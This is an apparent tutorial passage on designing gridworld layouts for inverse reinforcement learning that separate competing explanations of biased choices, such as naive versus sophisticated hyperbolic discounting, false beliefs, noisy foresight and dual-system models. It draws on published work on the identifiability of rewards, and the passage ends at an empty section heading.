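# Designing grid layouts that distinguish competing explanations of biased choices

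## Why one path through a grid can have several explanations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a numerical statement of what an agent values, from the agent's observed behaviour. Researchers often study it in a gridworld, a small map of square cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time from a start cell to one of several end points. The map is small enough for exact computation, and the agent's route provides information that its final choice alone would not. But people do not plan perfectly. An observer who allows for this has to infer both what the agent wanted and how its planning went wrong, and many combinations of the two lead to the same path. The number of such combinations depends on the grid's layout, meaning its walls, start cell, end points and the routes between them.

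*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a map that has a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to the start than D2, and the shortest route to the Cafe runs past D2. One walker, Alice, sets off along that route, turns left at D2 and eats there. Another walker, Beth, reaches the Cafe by a longer route that avoids D2.

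Alice's path is inefficient whichever meal she wanted. If she wanted a donut and the two branches are alike, D1 was nearer. If she wanted the Cafe, she was already heading there and should have kept going. Beth's path is also inefficient, because a shorter one was available. Each path still has several reasonable explanations. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the paths in their own words, people gave much the same kinds of reasons as those below.

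| Explanation | Alice, who ends at D2 | Beth, who takes the long way to the Cafe |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | She likes D2 better than D1 | She likes a longer walk |
| False belief | She does not know that D1 is open | She set out for the Noodle Shop, found it closed and settled for the Cafe |
| Temptation | She meant to reach the Cafe and gave in on the way | She expected to give in near D2 and stayed away from it |
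| Noise | She took a wrong turn | She wandered |

From here on, "temptation" means a lesser reward close enough to a route that an agent may prefer it when nearby, but not from far away. A detour, such as Beth's route, is a longer way to a goal that avoids the temptation.

These explanations lead to different conclusions about what the walker values. Alice values the Cafe above the donut she ate if she gave in to temptation, but not if she simply likes D2. Evans and colleagues make the same point with a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that assumes the person wanted each cigarette may predict the next one very well and still be wrong about what the person values, and a system that uses that model to make recommendations will recommend the wrong things. Counting choices does not help either. In another of their cases, a walker eats donuts in two episodes and at the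 Cafe in a third. A model without temptation infers a preference for donuts and treats the Cafe visit as noise, whereas their own model gives a probability of 0.59, only slightly better than even, that the walker prefers the Cafe.

### The grid as a decision process

To compare the explanations, an observer must turn each one into a model that assigns a probability to every path. The grid is a Markov decision process, so the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. The states are the cells, the actions are the moves, and a wall removes a move. An episode ends when the agent reaches an end point, and the reward it receives only there is called a terminal reward. The sequence of cells and moves in one episode is called a trajectory. In the restaurant map, Evans and colleagues split each restaurant's reward into a part that arrives immediately and a part that arrives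 one time-step later, to represent food that is pleasant at first and less so afterwards.

Consider first an agent with no bias at all. Let U(s, a) be the utility of taking action a in state s, and let EU(a; s) be the expected utility of that action: its own utility plus whatever the agent expects to collect afterwards. The agent chooses by the softmax rule,

C(a; s) ∝ exp(α · EU(a; s)),

where C(a; s) is the probability of the action and α controls the noise. At α = 0 the agent picks among its moves at random, and as α grows it comes ever closer to always taking the best one. If two moves differ by one unit of utility, the agent takes the better one 73 per cent of the time at α = 1 and more than 99 per cent of the time at α = 5.

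Inverse reinforcement learning usually allows for human error by adding softmax noise, which makes mistakes less likely the more utility they lose. Nothing in this rule makes an agent lean towards donuts when donuts are near. The smoker's lapses do lean in one direction, and so would Alice's if temptation is the right explanation. A model of temptation therefore needs something besides noise, and Evans and colleagues use the way the agent discounts the future.

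### Discounting and the reversal of preference

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it comes. Under exponential discounting, the standard assumption in economics and reinforcement learning, a reward n steps away has weight γⁿ, with γ between 0 and 1. If an agent is comparing a small reward with a larger one that comes one step later, delaying both by a month multiplies their values by the same number, so the agent's preference doesn't change.

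Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward n steps away the weight 1/(1 + kn), where a larger k means steeper discounting. One more step of delay matters less when the reward is already far away. With k = 1, moving a reward from now to one step away halves its weight, while moving it from thirty steps away to thirty-one reduces its weight by about 3 per cent. Evans and colleagues give the example of choosing between $100 and $110 a day later, with delays in days and k = 1. If the $100 is available today, it is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 110/2 = 55, so the person takes the $100. If the two sums are thirty and thirty-one days away, they are worth 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. As the days pass, the two options become equal when the $100 is nine days away (100/10 and 110/11), and after that the person prefers the $100.

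The reversal happens only for some pairs of sums. If the larger sum is X instead of $110, the person plans thirty days ahead to wait only if X is more than about $103, and abandons that plan on the day only if X is less than $200. The person is always impatient below that range and always patient above it. Alice's preference for the Cafe must fall in a similar range for her path to look like temptation. She must value the Cafe more than a donut, or she would not have set out for it, but not so much more that she would have walked past D2.

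A curved discount function produces a reversal only if the person also measures delays from the present, so that on day 30 they count from day 30 and no longer from day 0. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, a review of economic models of choices over time, note that if a person's successive selves all agreed on the same discount function, their preferences would be consistent even if it was not exponential. When every delay runs from the moment of choice, exponential weights are the only ones that rule out reversals. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, restate this older result for general decision processes. They also define a "resolute" agent, which discounts hyperbolically but always measures delays from the start. It makes its plan at the start and keeps to it, so a resolute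 Alice who set out for the Cafe would have eaten there.

### Naive and sophisticated agents

Hyperbolic discounting implies that an agent's preferences will change, but it does not alone determine what the agent expects to do later. In their 1999 economics paper *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin compared two extreme cases. A naive person believes that her future selves will want what she wants now, while a sophisticated person knows exactly how her preferences will shift. They have the same preferences and differ only in their beliefs about their own future behaviour. Partly naive people, who know they have the bias but underestimate it, lie between these extremes.

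Evans and colleagues carry this distinction over to the grid. Their agent's expected utility has an extra argument, the delay d, which counts how many steps ahead of the present an imagined action lies:

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(a′; s′, d + 1)]

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α · EU(a; s, d))

Here s′ is the state that the action leads to, a′ is the action that the agent expects to take there, and E is the average over both. The definition is recursive. To value a move, the agent imagines the next state, imagines its own choice in that state, values that choice in the same way one step further off, and so on until the episode ends. With k = 0 the delay drops out and the unbiased agent is left. The two kinds of biased agent share both equations. They part only over the distribution from which each draws the imagined next action:

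Naive: a′ ∼ C(s′, d + 1)

Sophisticated: a′ ∼ C(s′, 0)

The naive agent imagines its later self choosing at delay d + 1, as though still at a distance from the options, while the sophisticated agent imagines its later self choosing at delay 0, with the options right in front of it. Both agents choose at delay 0 when they arrive in a state, so only the sophisticated agent's forecast is correct. The two agents give the consequences of the later choice the same discounted weight but disagree about what that choice will be.

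In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent can buy a gym membership (utility −1) or go home (0). After buying, it can exercise (−16) and enjoy the benefits one step later (30), or go home (0). Assume k = 1 and no noise. While outside, the naive agent evaluates the choice inside the gym at delay 1. Exercise is then worth −16/2 + 30/3 = +2, so the agent expects to exercise. Membership is worth −1 + 2 = +1, and the agent buys it. Once inside, it chooses at delay 0, where exercise is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home without exercising. The sophisticated agent makes that last calculation while still outside. It expects to go home after buying, which makes membership worth −1, so it doesn't buy.

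Alice is the naive agent on the restaurant map. At the start, the Cafe has the higher discounted value, and she wrongly expects this to still be true when she is beside D2. Beth has much the same preferences, but she predicts what she would do beside D2 and takes the detour.

Sophistication can make an agent give in to temptation sooner. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a person with a coupon for one film and four Saturdays on which to use it, where the films get better every week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. They use a simplified relative of hyperbolic discounting, in which anything that is not happening today counts for half, however far off it is. The naive person plans to wait for the last film, but on the third Saturday 8 now beats half of 13, so he uses the coupon then. The sophisticated person foresees that she would do the same. On the second Saturday, waiting would therefore get her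 the 8, which counts for 4, so she would take the 5. Knowing this on the first Saturday, she values waiting at 2.5 and takes the film worth 3, two weeks before the naive person uses his coupon.

How foresight changes an agent's choices thus depends on what the agent can do about the temptation it foresees. The person with the coupon cannot commit herself to the later film, but Beth can take a detour. Without the detour, according to Evans and colleagues, Beth would go straight to D1 unless she valued the Cafe enough to predict correctly that she could walk past D2. O'Donoghue and Rabin add that naive and sophisticated people behave the same in a single choice between doing something now and doing it at a fixed later time, because there is no later decision to forecast. A path can therefore show whether an agent is naive or sophisticated only if the grid gives the agent at least two decisions,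 with the temptation in reach at the later one.

### What a path does to the odds

The observer now has a set of candidate agents, each of which assigns a probability to every trajectory. Evans and colleagues describe a candidate, θ, by five things: its beliefs about the state of the world (which restaurants are open, for instance), its utilities, its type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), its discount parameter k and its noise parameter α. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate after the observer has seen the trajectory:

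P(θ | trajectory) ∝ P(trajectory | θ) · P(θ)

The prior P(θ) is what the observer believed about θ before seeing the path. Evans and colleagues assumed it was uniform over a bounded range for each component. If the result of every move is certain, the likelihood P(trajectory | θ) is the product of the choice probabilities C of each move in the path.

Noise can explain any path, but only weakly, because it spreads its probability over so many paths. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its moves. If an agent moves entirely at random on an open grid with four moves in every cell, it produces any particular path of eight moves with probability 1/4⁸, or one in 65,536.

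Explanations that work only for special values are penalised in a similar way. To judge a whole type, such as "naive", the observer averages its likelihood over all the utilities the agent might have. Suppose that a naive agent takes Alice's path with probability 0.9 when the Cafe's value lies in the right band, and almost never otherwise, and that this band has a prior probability of 0.2. The average is about 0.18. If an agent who does not know about D1 takes the same path with probability 0.9 over half of the prior, its average is 0.45, and the path favours the false belief by 2.5 to 1. These figures are invented, but Evans and colleagues report the same effect. When the observer knows nothing of the agent's beliefs, they find that false beliefs and plain preferences score above temptation, which they attribute to the narrow range of utilities that temptation requires.

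For two rival explanations, Bayes' rule is easiest to read as a statement about odds:

P(θ₁ | trajectory) / P(θ₂ | trajectory) = [P(trajectory | θ₁) / P(trajectory | θ₂)] × [P(θ₁) / P(θ₂)]

The odds between two explanations after observing a path are the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods. If both explanations give the path the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change, even if the path is surprising. Observing the same path again does not help, because the ratio is 1 each time.

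The layout determines whether one path has several explanations. On a restaurant map without the detour, a sophisticated agent who moderately prefers the Cafe and an unbiased agent who likes donuts best both walk straight to D1. The donut lover goes there because it is the nearest donut shop, and the sophisticated agent because she expects to end up with a donut anyway. If there is little noise, the path is almost equally likely for both agents, so an observer who began undecided between them stays undecided. When the detour is open, the donut lover still goes to D1, but the sophisticated agent takes the long way to the Cafe. If she takes that route with probability 0.9 and the donut lover takes it with probability 0.01, seeing it once moves even odds to 90 to 1 in favor of the sophisticated agent.

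Adding an opening to a wall can therefore reveal more than any number of further walks on the old map, and an observer can calculate in advance how many bits of information a given layout is expected to provide. An observer can't always find such an opening. Skalse and Abate prove that some ambiguity about the reward remains even when the observer knows the agent's behaviour completely. Ericson and Laibson list mechanisms quite unlike hyperbolic discounting that also pull people towards whatever is near, including the effort of resisting a visible option and a real risk that a promised reward never arrives.

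## Writing down the rival hypotheses and finding those no layout can separate

To choose a new map, an observer needs to know what each explanation predicts on it. Saying that Alice gave in to temptation explains her path on one map but doesn't predict her path on the next. So the first step is to write each explanation as a program that takes a layout and returns the probability of every trajectory.

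Such a program contains a reward function R, which lists what each end point is worth to the agent, and a planner p, which turns those values into moves on a given map. The program reads in the cells and legal moves, works backwards from the end points to compute the value the agent assigns to each move, and uses the softmax rule to turn these values into path probabilities. Rival explanations differ in R or in how the agent values a move. Unknown parameters, such as the discount parameter k, are also inputs and have their own prior.

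If rewards arrive only at end points and the agent does not discount, a long route is worth as much as a short one, so a consistent agent would take Beth's detour as readily as the direct path. The programs below therefore apply a small penalty for each step, which the arithmetic leaves out.

### The catalogue of planners

The simplest program is a consistent agent with unknown rewards. It covers walkers who like the goal best, walkers who like the temptation best, and walkers who are merely impatient. With exponential discounting at γ = 0.8, a goal worth 10 that is eight steps away counts for 1.68, and a temptation worth 4 that is three steps away counts for 2.05. The impatient agent therefore goes to the temptation, just as an agent that preferred the temptation would. A second layout with the goal one step beyond the temptation separates the two, because the goal then counts for 4.1 and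 the impatient agent continues to it.

The next hypotheses are the naive and sophisticated discounters, whose equations were given earlier. A similar hypothesis is an agent with a short planning horizon, which gives full weight to rewards up to n steps away and none to anything further. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) simulates such an agent on a grid, where it heads for whatever reward is close without considering the larger one. It resembles the naive discounter near a temptation, but not everywhere. Suppose a temptation worth 4 is one step away and a goal worth 10 is five steps away. A naive discounter with k = 1 compares 4/2 = 2 with 10/6 = 1.67 and stops at the temptation, while an agent with a horizon of five steps compares 4 with 10 and walks on. Five steps earlier, the discounter was heading for the goal (10/11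 against 4/7), whereas the short-horizon agent could see neither reward and had no reason to prefer any direction.

Modeling a false belief requires a program with two maps, the real one and the one the agent believes. The agent plans on its own map and corrects it when it sees something that doesn't fit. It therefore changes course where it gets new information, whereas a discounter does so where the discounted values of its options cross. A bend in a corridor can put these two points in different places.

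Some planners have the right map but misjudge how reliably their moves work. On Shah and colleagues' grid, every move has some chance of failing and sending the agent sideways. Their overconfident agent overestimates the probability of a move's most likely outcome, and it takes the shortest path even when this runs beside a region of negative reward. Their underconfident agent underestimates that probability and takes a long detour around a danger it would probably never have met. If moves never fail, the overconfident agent has nothing to misjudge and behaves exactly like a consistent one.

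*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) explains temptation without hyperbolic discounting. Its agent has two reward functions. System 1, fast and automatic, assigns a reward of 1 to a donut and 0 to a kale smoothie. System 2, slow and deliberate, assigns −1 to the donut and 1 to the kale. System 2 decides, but overruling system 1 has a control cost of ψ times the reward system 1 loses. Kale is then worth 1 − ψ and the donut −1, so the agent takes the kale only if ψ is at most 2. If the snacks arrive one step later, and systems 1 and 2 discount exponentially with factors γ₁ < γ₂, the threshold rises to 2γ₂/γ₁. An agent whose ψ lies between the two thresholds commits to kale for tomorrow but eats a donut if the snacks are available today.

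Peysakhovich puts both snacks on a grid as end points, with γ₁ = 0.6, γ₂ = 0.99 and ψ = 5. For a single choice between equally distant snacks, the thresholds are 2 with no delay, 3.3 with a delay of one step and 5.4 with two, so the agent would choose the donut from up to one step away and the kale from any greater distance. On the grid, an agent that starts in the corner walks around the donut to the kale. Its distance from the donut depends on how the program computes the control cost. In Peysakhovich's naive version, the program computes the cost as if all later moves will follow system 1's own best plan. Every step that passes up the donut then has a control cost, which is higher the nearer the donut is, so the agent stays very far from it. In the sophisticated version, the program uses the moves that the agent will really make. Those moves already rule out the donut, so passing close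 to it adds nothing to the control cost, and the agent passes exactly one step away.

The distinction between naive and sophisticated agents therefore predicts different behavior in the two theories. Among hyperbolic discounters, only the sophisticated agent takes a detour. In the dual-system model both agents do, and the naive one takes the longer detour. Fitting the wrong version can also distort the inferred preferences. Peysakhovich generated 50 noisy trajectories from starting cells across the grid and fitted each model to them. The rational-agent fit wrongly implied that the agent liked donuts, because the agent ate them whenever it started nearby. The naive dual-system model also gave incorrect preferences when fitted to data from the sophisticated version, but the sophisticated model put the preferences in the right order even on naive data.

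The table assumes a grid with a temptation beside the direct route to a goal, and a detour that branches off before the temptation. Unless otherwise noted, the agent values the goal moderately more than the temptation.

| Hypothesis | With the temptation within reach | At the fork where the detour begins | What the layout needs to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, prefers the goal | Walks past | Direct route | A goal and a temptation |
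| Consistent, prefers the temptation | Stops | Direct route, as far as the temptation | A nearer copy of the temptation, off the direct route |
| Naive discounter | Stops | Direct route | The same nearer copy, which it passes up |
| Sophisticated discounter | Stops, if it starts there | Detour, if the goal repays the extra steps | A detour that begins before the temptation is within reach |
| Short horizon | Stops, unless the goal is within the horizon too | No preference while both rewards are out of range | Open ground before the first reward |
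| False belief | Acts on its own map until it sees otherwise | Whichever route is best on its own map | A bend that hides an end point |
| Overconfident about slipping | Walks past | Shortest route, even beside a hazard | Moves that can fail, next to a penalty |
| Underconfident about slipping | Walks past | Long way round any hazard | Moves that can fail, next to a penalty |
| Dual-system | Stops, if it starts very close | Detour, wide or narrow depending on the version | Detours at several distances from the temptation |

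Three of these hypotheses can explain why an agent takes a detour: sophistication, underconfidence and the dual-system conflict. A detour is strong evidence for temptation only if the direct route carries no other danger.

### Noisy foresight as a rival to hyperbolic discounting

All the discounters so far care less about later rewards. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe an agent that cares about them just as much but sees them less clearly. Suppose a reward is really worth u. From t steps away the agent forms an estimate s, equal to u plus random noise, and it knows that rewards of this sort are worth μ on average, with variance σᵤ². Its best guess, by Bayes' rule, lies between the estimate and the average:

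guess = μ + D(t)·(s − μ), with D(t) = 1/(1 + noise variance at t / σᵤ²)

If the noise variance grows in proportion to the distance, as σₑ²t, then D(t) = 1/(1 + kt) with k = σₑ²/σᵤ². When μ is zero, the average guess is u/(1 + kt), so an agent with no impatience produces the hyperbolic formula.

Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who sees a pothole far ahead. Hitting it would lower the driver's utility by 4, and steering around it now would lower it by 2. But most potholes lower utility by about 1, and the driver's view is poor (a noise variance of 9 against a prior variance of 1), so the driver estimates a loss of 1.3 on average. Because that is less than the loss from steering, the driver keeps going and hits the pothole. An onlooker might infer that the driver didn't care about the near future. Gabaix and Laibson also cite an experiment in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards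 by 10 per cent a second in an abstract choice task, but hardly at all when the same delays were part of a foraging task.

This agent reverses its preferences as rewards come closer because its information improves. An analyst who fits an ordinary discounting model to its choices between earlier and later rewards will provably recover D(t) as if it were a true discount function. So such choices alone can't show which theory is right, however many the analyst collects.

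The theories make different predictions about commitment. The noisy forecaster has no self-control problem and expects its later choices to be better informed than its present ones, so it will not give anything up to restrict them. On a grid, a detour that only serves to avoid the temptation is such a restriction, and only the sophisticated discounter will take extra steps to follow it. The cleanest version of this layout has two routes of equal length to the goal, one of which passes the temptation. Only the sophisticated discounter then has a reason to choose the route that avoids it.

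The detour can't separate the noisy forecaster from the naive discounter, because both refuse it. Gabaix and Laibson state that their agent behaves like a naive one here, so the layout has to vary something besides the route. One possibility is an end point that is worse than the agent has learned to expect. Suppose end points are worth μ = 1 on average, k = 0.1, and the agent can choose between 0.6 one step away and 0.5 ten steps away. The naive discounter compares 0.55 with 0.25 and chooses the near reward. The noisy forecaster's guesses are pulled towards 1, the distant one more strongly, so on average it compares 0.64 with 0.75 and chooses the distant reward, even though it is worse. However, the test only works if μ is well above zero, and Gabaix and Laibson give several reasons why it will often be close to zero.

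Repetition and clear labelling may be more practical. Gabaix and Laibson predict less apparent discounting when people have experience of the choice, more time to think, or higher stakes. They cite an experiment in which giving people an extra hour before they decided how to spread out some work lowered the measured discount rate by 16 percentage points. On a grid, an observer could let the agent taste or inspect each reward before the first move, or run the same layout several times. Noisy foresight implies that reversals will then fade, whereas a discounter with a fixed k will keep reversing. A real person who starts out naive might also learn about their own weakness, but they should then start to take the detour, whereas someone who learns what the rewards are worth should walk straight past the temptation.

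The two accounts can both be true. Gabaix and Laibson expect noisy foresight to exist alongside ordinary impatience and present bias, so the catalogue should also include a program that mixes them.

### Why behaviour alone cannot fix the planner

Every planner added to the catalogue makes it more realistic but also allows more explanations of the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that if the observer admits every possible planner, then for any reward function R and any complete behaviour π (the move the agent makes in every state), there is a planner p with p(R) = π. One such planner ignores its input and always returns π. Alice might have a planner that takes her to D2 regardless of what she wants, in which case her path provides no evidence about what she wants.

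A preference for simpler explanations does not rule out absurd planners like this one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By this measure, two absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible. One pairs a planner that ignores its input with a reward of zero everywhere. The other pairs a greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever move the agent makes and 0 for every other. Any explanation must at least encode π, and these two take only a few more lines than that. A sensible explanation also has to state how strong each bias is and when it acts, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes it longer. The whole comparison assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

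Their other construction is more troublesome for layout design. For any planner p, define the planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), the same behaviour as the original pair. If Beth is a sophisticated discounter who likes the Cafe, her double is an agent who hates the Cafe and plans so badly that she always ends up where she least wants to be. Describing the double takes only two extra minus signs. The two behave identically on every possible map, so no layout can separate them.

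Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs some "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly sensible planning, which observation cannot supply. They add that people already share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The catalogue above is an assumption of this kind. Because it contains no planner that seeks out the worst end point, an observer who uses it has already assumed that Beth does not hate the Cafe.

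### What stays hidden when the planner is known

Settling on one planner does not settle the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a consistent agent that gets a bonus for acting randomly, weighted by λ. The best behaviour for this agent is a softmax rule with α = 1/λ. They prove that if every move has some positive probability π(a|s), then for any function v on the states there is exactly one reward function that produces that behaviour and makes v(s) the value of being in state s. When a move from s always leads to s′, the reward is

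f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·v(s′)

Since v is arbitrary, a family of reward functions fits the same behaviour. On a grid of 30 cells with four moves in each, the reward function has 120 numbers. The move probabilities in each cell add up to one, so the behaviour gives only 90 independent numbers, leaving 30 free.

An observer who lets every move in every cell have its own reward can explain any behavior on a single layout, including Alice's turn at D2 and Beth's detour, without invoking bias. The behavior could always come from a consistent agent with unusual tastes. The restriction to terminal rewards prevents this. With four end points there are four unknown values instead of 120, and a consistent agent can no longer produce every pattern of choices. If the restriction is false, for example because Beth enjoys the longer street, an observer may wrongly attribute her detour to self-control.

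Skalse and Abate work out how much of the reward remains hidden when an agent discounts hyperbolically or in some other non-exponential way. They assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps and that the observer knows the complete behaviour, the map, the discount function, the noise level and whether the agent is naive or sophisticated. Let Q(s, a) be the value the agent assigns to move a in state s. They prove that two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when their Q values differ by an amount Φ(s) that depends on the state but not on the move. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences in Q between moves available in the same state, so adding the same amount to all of them has no effect. For any choice of Φ, working backwards from the end of the episode produces a reward function that fits the behaviour.

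How strongly the agent prefers one move to another in each state therefore stays the same, but a different kind of agent may act differently under the changed rewards. Suppose a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 can go home for 0, or enter a building that gives −3 at once and 4 a step later. Entering is worth −3 + 4/2 = −1 to this agent. If the building instead gave −1 at once and nothing later, entering would still be worth −1, and the agent would behave identically. But an agent that does not discount would enter the first building, for a total of 1, and avoid the second. The observer therefore cannot tell from the hyperbolic agent's behaviour whether advising it to enter would help it.

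Skalse and Abate show how general this is. Their result covers any map with bounded episodes where the agent's choice of move affects the chance of reaching at least one non-terminal state, which includes nearly every map. For any true reward on such a map, another reward leads to the same hyperbolic behaviour but a different best policy under exponential discounting, unless γ equals the weight that the hyperbolic agent gives to a reward one step away. With k = 1 that weight is 1/2, and at γ = 1/2 the guarantee covers only some maps, because the two discount functions still differ at longer delays.

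The theorem allows any reward for each move, and a layout with terminal rewards can do better. Suppose the observer knows that walking is worth nothing in itself, and adds a closed corridor that reaches the building one step later. At the corridor's entrance, the first building is worth −3/2 + 4/3 = −0.17 and the second −1/2, so the agent should enter the corridor more often in the first case. If the corridor itself might be worth 0.33 to the agent, the tie returns. How well the new layout separates the two cases therefore depends on how sound the assumption about walking is.

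### Assumptions that narrow the field

Shah and colleagues name three assumptions that could make inference possible when the planner is unknown. The mildest is that the agent plans in the same way on sufficiently similar maps. This rules out a planner with a special rule for each layout, but not the negated planner, which is as consistent across similar maps as the original.

The assumption seems reasonable over a single session of similar grids, but Shah and colleagues call it strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. The evidence that Gabaix and Laibson collect supports this concern. Discount rates measured in one domain correlate only weakly with those measured in another, and they change with experience and time to think. An observer who changes the rewards from food to money between layouts, or leaves the difficult layouts until the participant is tired,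 can no longer treat the choices as coming from one planner with fixed biases. Repeating an early layout at the end gives a partial check.

The next assumption is that the agent is near-optimal, meaning that it does reasonably well by its own standards. This rules out the negated planner, because a near-optimal agent that hated the Cafe would not always end up there. But the informative layouts are the ones where people do badly. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's coupon example, the sophisticated person takes a film worth 3 when one worth 13 was available later. An observer who assumed she was near-optimal would have to conclude that she did not like the later film much. The assumption is safer when limited to plain layouts with no temptation, and a design should include a few of these.

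The third assumption, the most powerful of the three, is that the observer knows the reward in some episodes and can learn the planner from those. If an agent known to like the Cafe walks there, that rules out the negated planner, which would have sent the agent somewhere else. If the agent's path changes when the known rewards change, its planner depends on them. But what the observer learns applies to episodes with unknown rewards only if the planner is the same in both, so this assumption depends on the first. Known rewards are also hard to make tempting. An experimenter knows the value of a token that participants can exchange for money next week, but the token may not tempt them the way a donut does. Shah and colleagues got mixed results when they tried to learn planners from episodes with known rewards.

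When an agent's values are unknown, a few simple layouts can sometimes reveal their order before any temptation appears. If two end points are equally far from the start and nothing lies on the way, every discount function multiplies both values by the same weight. The consistent agent and both hyperbolic discounters then favour the end point they value more, and the noisy forecaster does so on average. These layouts would mislead about the dual-system agent, because it has two sets of values.

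### What several layouts add, and what they presuppose

Showing one agent several layouts can reduce the ambiguity much further, and researchers have proved how much further for some planners. In Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the observer can add known rewards to the agent's own unknown ones. From every cell but one, the agent can stay or move to the remaining reference cell, where the total reward is zero. If it stays, its own reward for that cell plus the added reward must be at least zero, and if it moves, the sum must be at most zero. By adjusting the added rewards each round, the observer halves the range of possible values for every cell at once. After ten rounds, a value initially known only to lie between −1 and 1 is confined to an interval about 0.002 wide. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement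 Learning*, obtain a similar result for an observer who can show the agent any environment. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

The proof by Amin and colleagues assumes that the agent acts optimally in every task. On the map they use, staying gives the same reward at every step and leaving gives zero forever, so the agent never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. A noiseless hyperbolic discounter would therefore make the same choices there as a consistent agent. This makes the procedure good for learning what an agent values, but it reveals nothing about how the agent discounts or goes wrong. The procedure also requires the observer to choose the tasks. When tasks arrive in an arbitrary order, Amin and colleagues can limit the number of mistakes the observer makes in predicting the agent, but they cannot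 guarantee that it ever learns the reward.

Cao and colleagues need only two environments to identify the reward. The agent has the same reward in both, but either its moves lead to different places or its discount factor differs. Each combination of a cell and a move gives one linear equation in the unknown values of the cells. On the grid of 30 cells, that makes 120 equations for 60 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, in a sense they define precisely, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant.

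An experimenter cannot set a person's discount factor, so the layouts have to differ instead, and one new opening in a wall does not change enough moves. A move that leads to the same cell on both maps adds no information, and each move that leads to a different cell removes at most one of the 30 free numbers. One of the 30 is the harmless constant, so if every move may have its own reward, at least 29 moves have to be redirected. Cao and colleagues also warn that equations with a unique solution can still be badly conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated behaviour become large errors in the reward. If only four terminal rewards are unknown, the task is far smaller, and a few well-placed changes may be enough.

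Both sets of results assume that the observer knows how the agent plans. Amin and colleagues assume an optimal agent, and Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the form of the softmax rule, the noise level and the discount factors. Neither proof covers an observer who doesn't know whether the walker is naive, sophisticated or short-sighted. But Cao and colleagues also prove that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments either determines the reward or can't be explained by any single reward. If no reward fits both, the assumed planner is wrong. A single layout can't show this when rewards are unrestricted, because some reward always fits. Several layouts can, so they can be used to test the planners in a catalogue against each other.

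### Merging hypotheses or widening the design space

If the catalogue of programs is finite, an observer can compute which ones are worth treating as separate hypotheses. The design space is the set of layouts under consideration, such as every arrangement of walls on a six-by-six grid with three end points. To compare programs A and B, the observer takes each setting of A's parameters and searches for a single setting of B's that gives the same trajectory probabilities on every layout in the design space. If B matches A only when its value for the Cafe is 5 on one layout and 9 on another, no single setting works, and the two layouts together can separate the programs.

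With noise, two programs rarely make identical predictions, so the check needs a tolerance. A convenient measure is half the sum, over all trajectories, of the absolute difference between the probabilities the two programs assign. It runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no trajectory in common. If it equals 0.01, an observer who starts undecided and sees one trajectory will name the right program 50.5 per cent of the time at best. If no layout in the space gives a much higher value, even a large experiment will have difficulty distinguishing the programs, and the observer should treat them as one.

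Several pairs in the catalogue fail this check on an ordinary grid. Overconfident and consistent agents behave the same wherever moves never fail, and naive and sophisticated discounters behave the same wherever there is only one real decision. The naive discounter and the noisy forecaster behave almost the same if the agent sees each layout once and every end point is either good or absent. The observer can widen the space of layouts by adding cells where the agent may slip for the first pair, a second decision for the second, and repeated episodes with rewards the agent has already sampled for the third. No space of layouts can separate Beth from her Cafe-hating double, so only an assumption can rule one of them out.

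When widening is impossible or impractical, the observer should merge the two programs into a single hypothesis, add their prior probabilities, and report the result under a name that covers both. Merging loses nothing important if the observer only wants to know where Alice would like to eat, because the naive discounter and the noisy forecaster both value the Cafe above the donut. But the observer can't tell from the merged hypothesis how to help her get there. The noisy forecaster needs better information about the food, while the naive discounter needs a route that keeps her away from the donuts and would not choose one herself.

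## Placing the goals, the temptation and the routes

Once each explanation is written as a program, a designer can work out what it predicts before drawing any walls. If rewards arrive only at end points, these predictions depend mainly on a few distances, and the designer can write each desired prediction as an inequality between those distances. The designer then looks for a grid that satisfies all the inequalities.

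This layout is a reduced version of the restaurant map. It has one goal, V, and two identical copies of a lesser reward, D1 and D2, and it should send four agents along four different paths. Two of the agents are consistent and discount exponentially, by a factor of 0.95 per step. The V-lover values V at 9 and D at 4, and the D-lover has these values swapped. The other two agents, one naive and one sophisticated, discount hyperbolically. Both have the V-lover's values and k = 1, so a reward u that is n steps away is worth u/(1 + n) to them.

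### Deriving the distances

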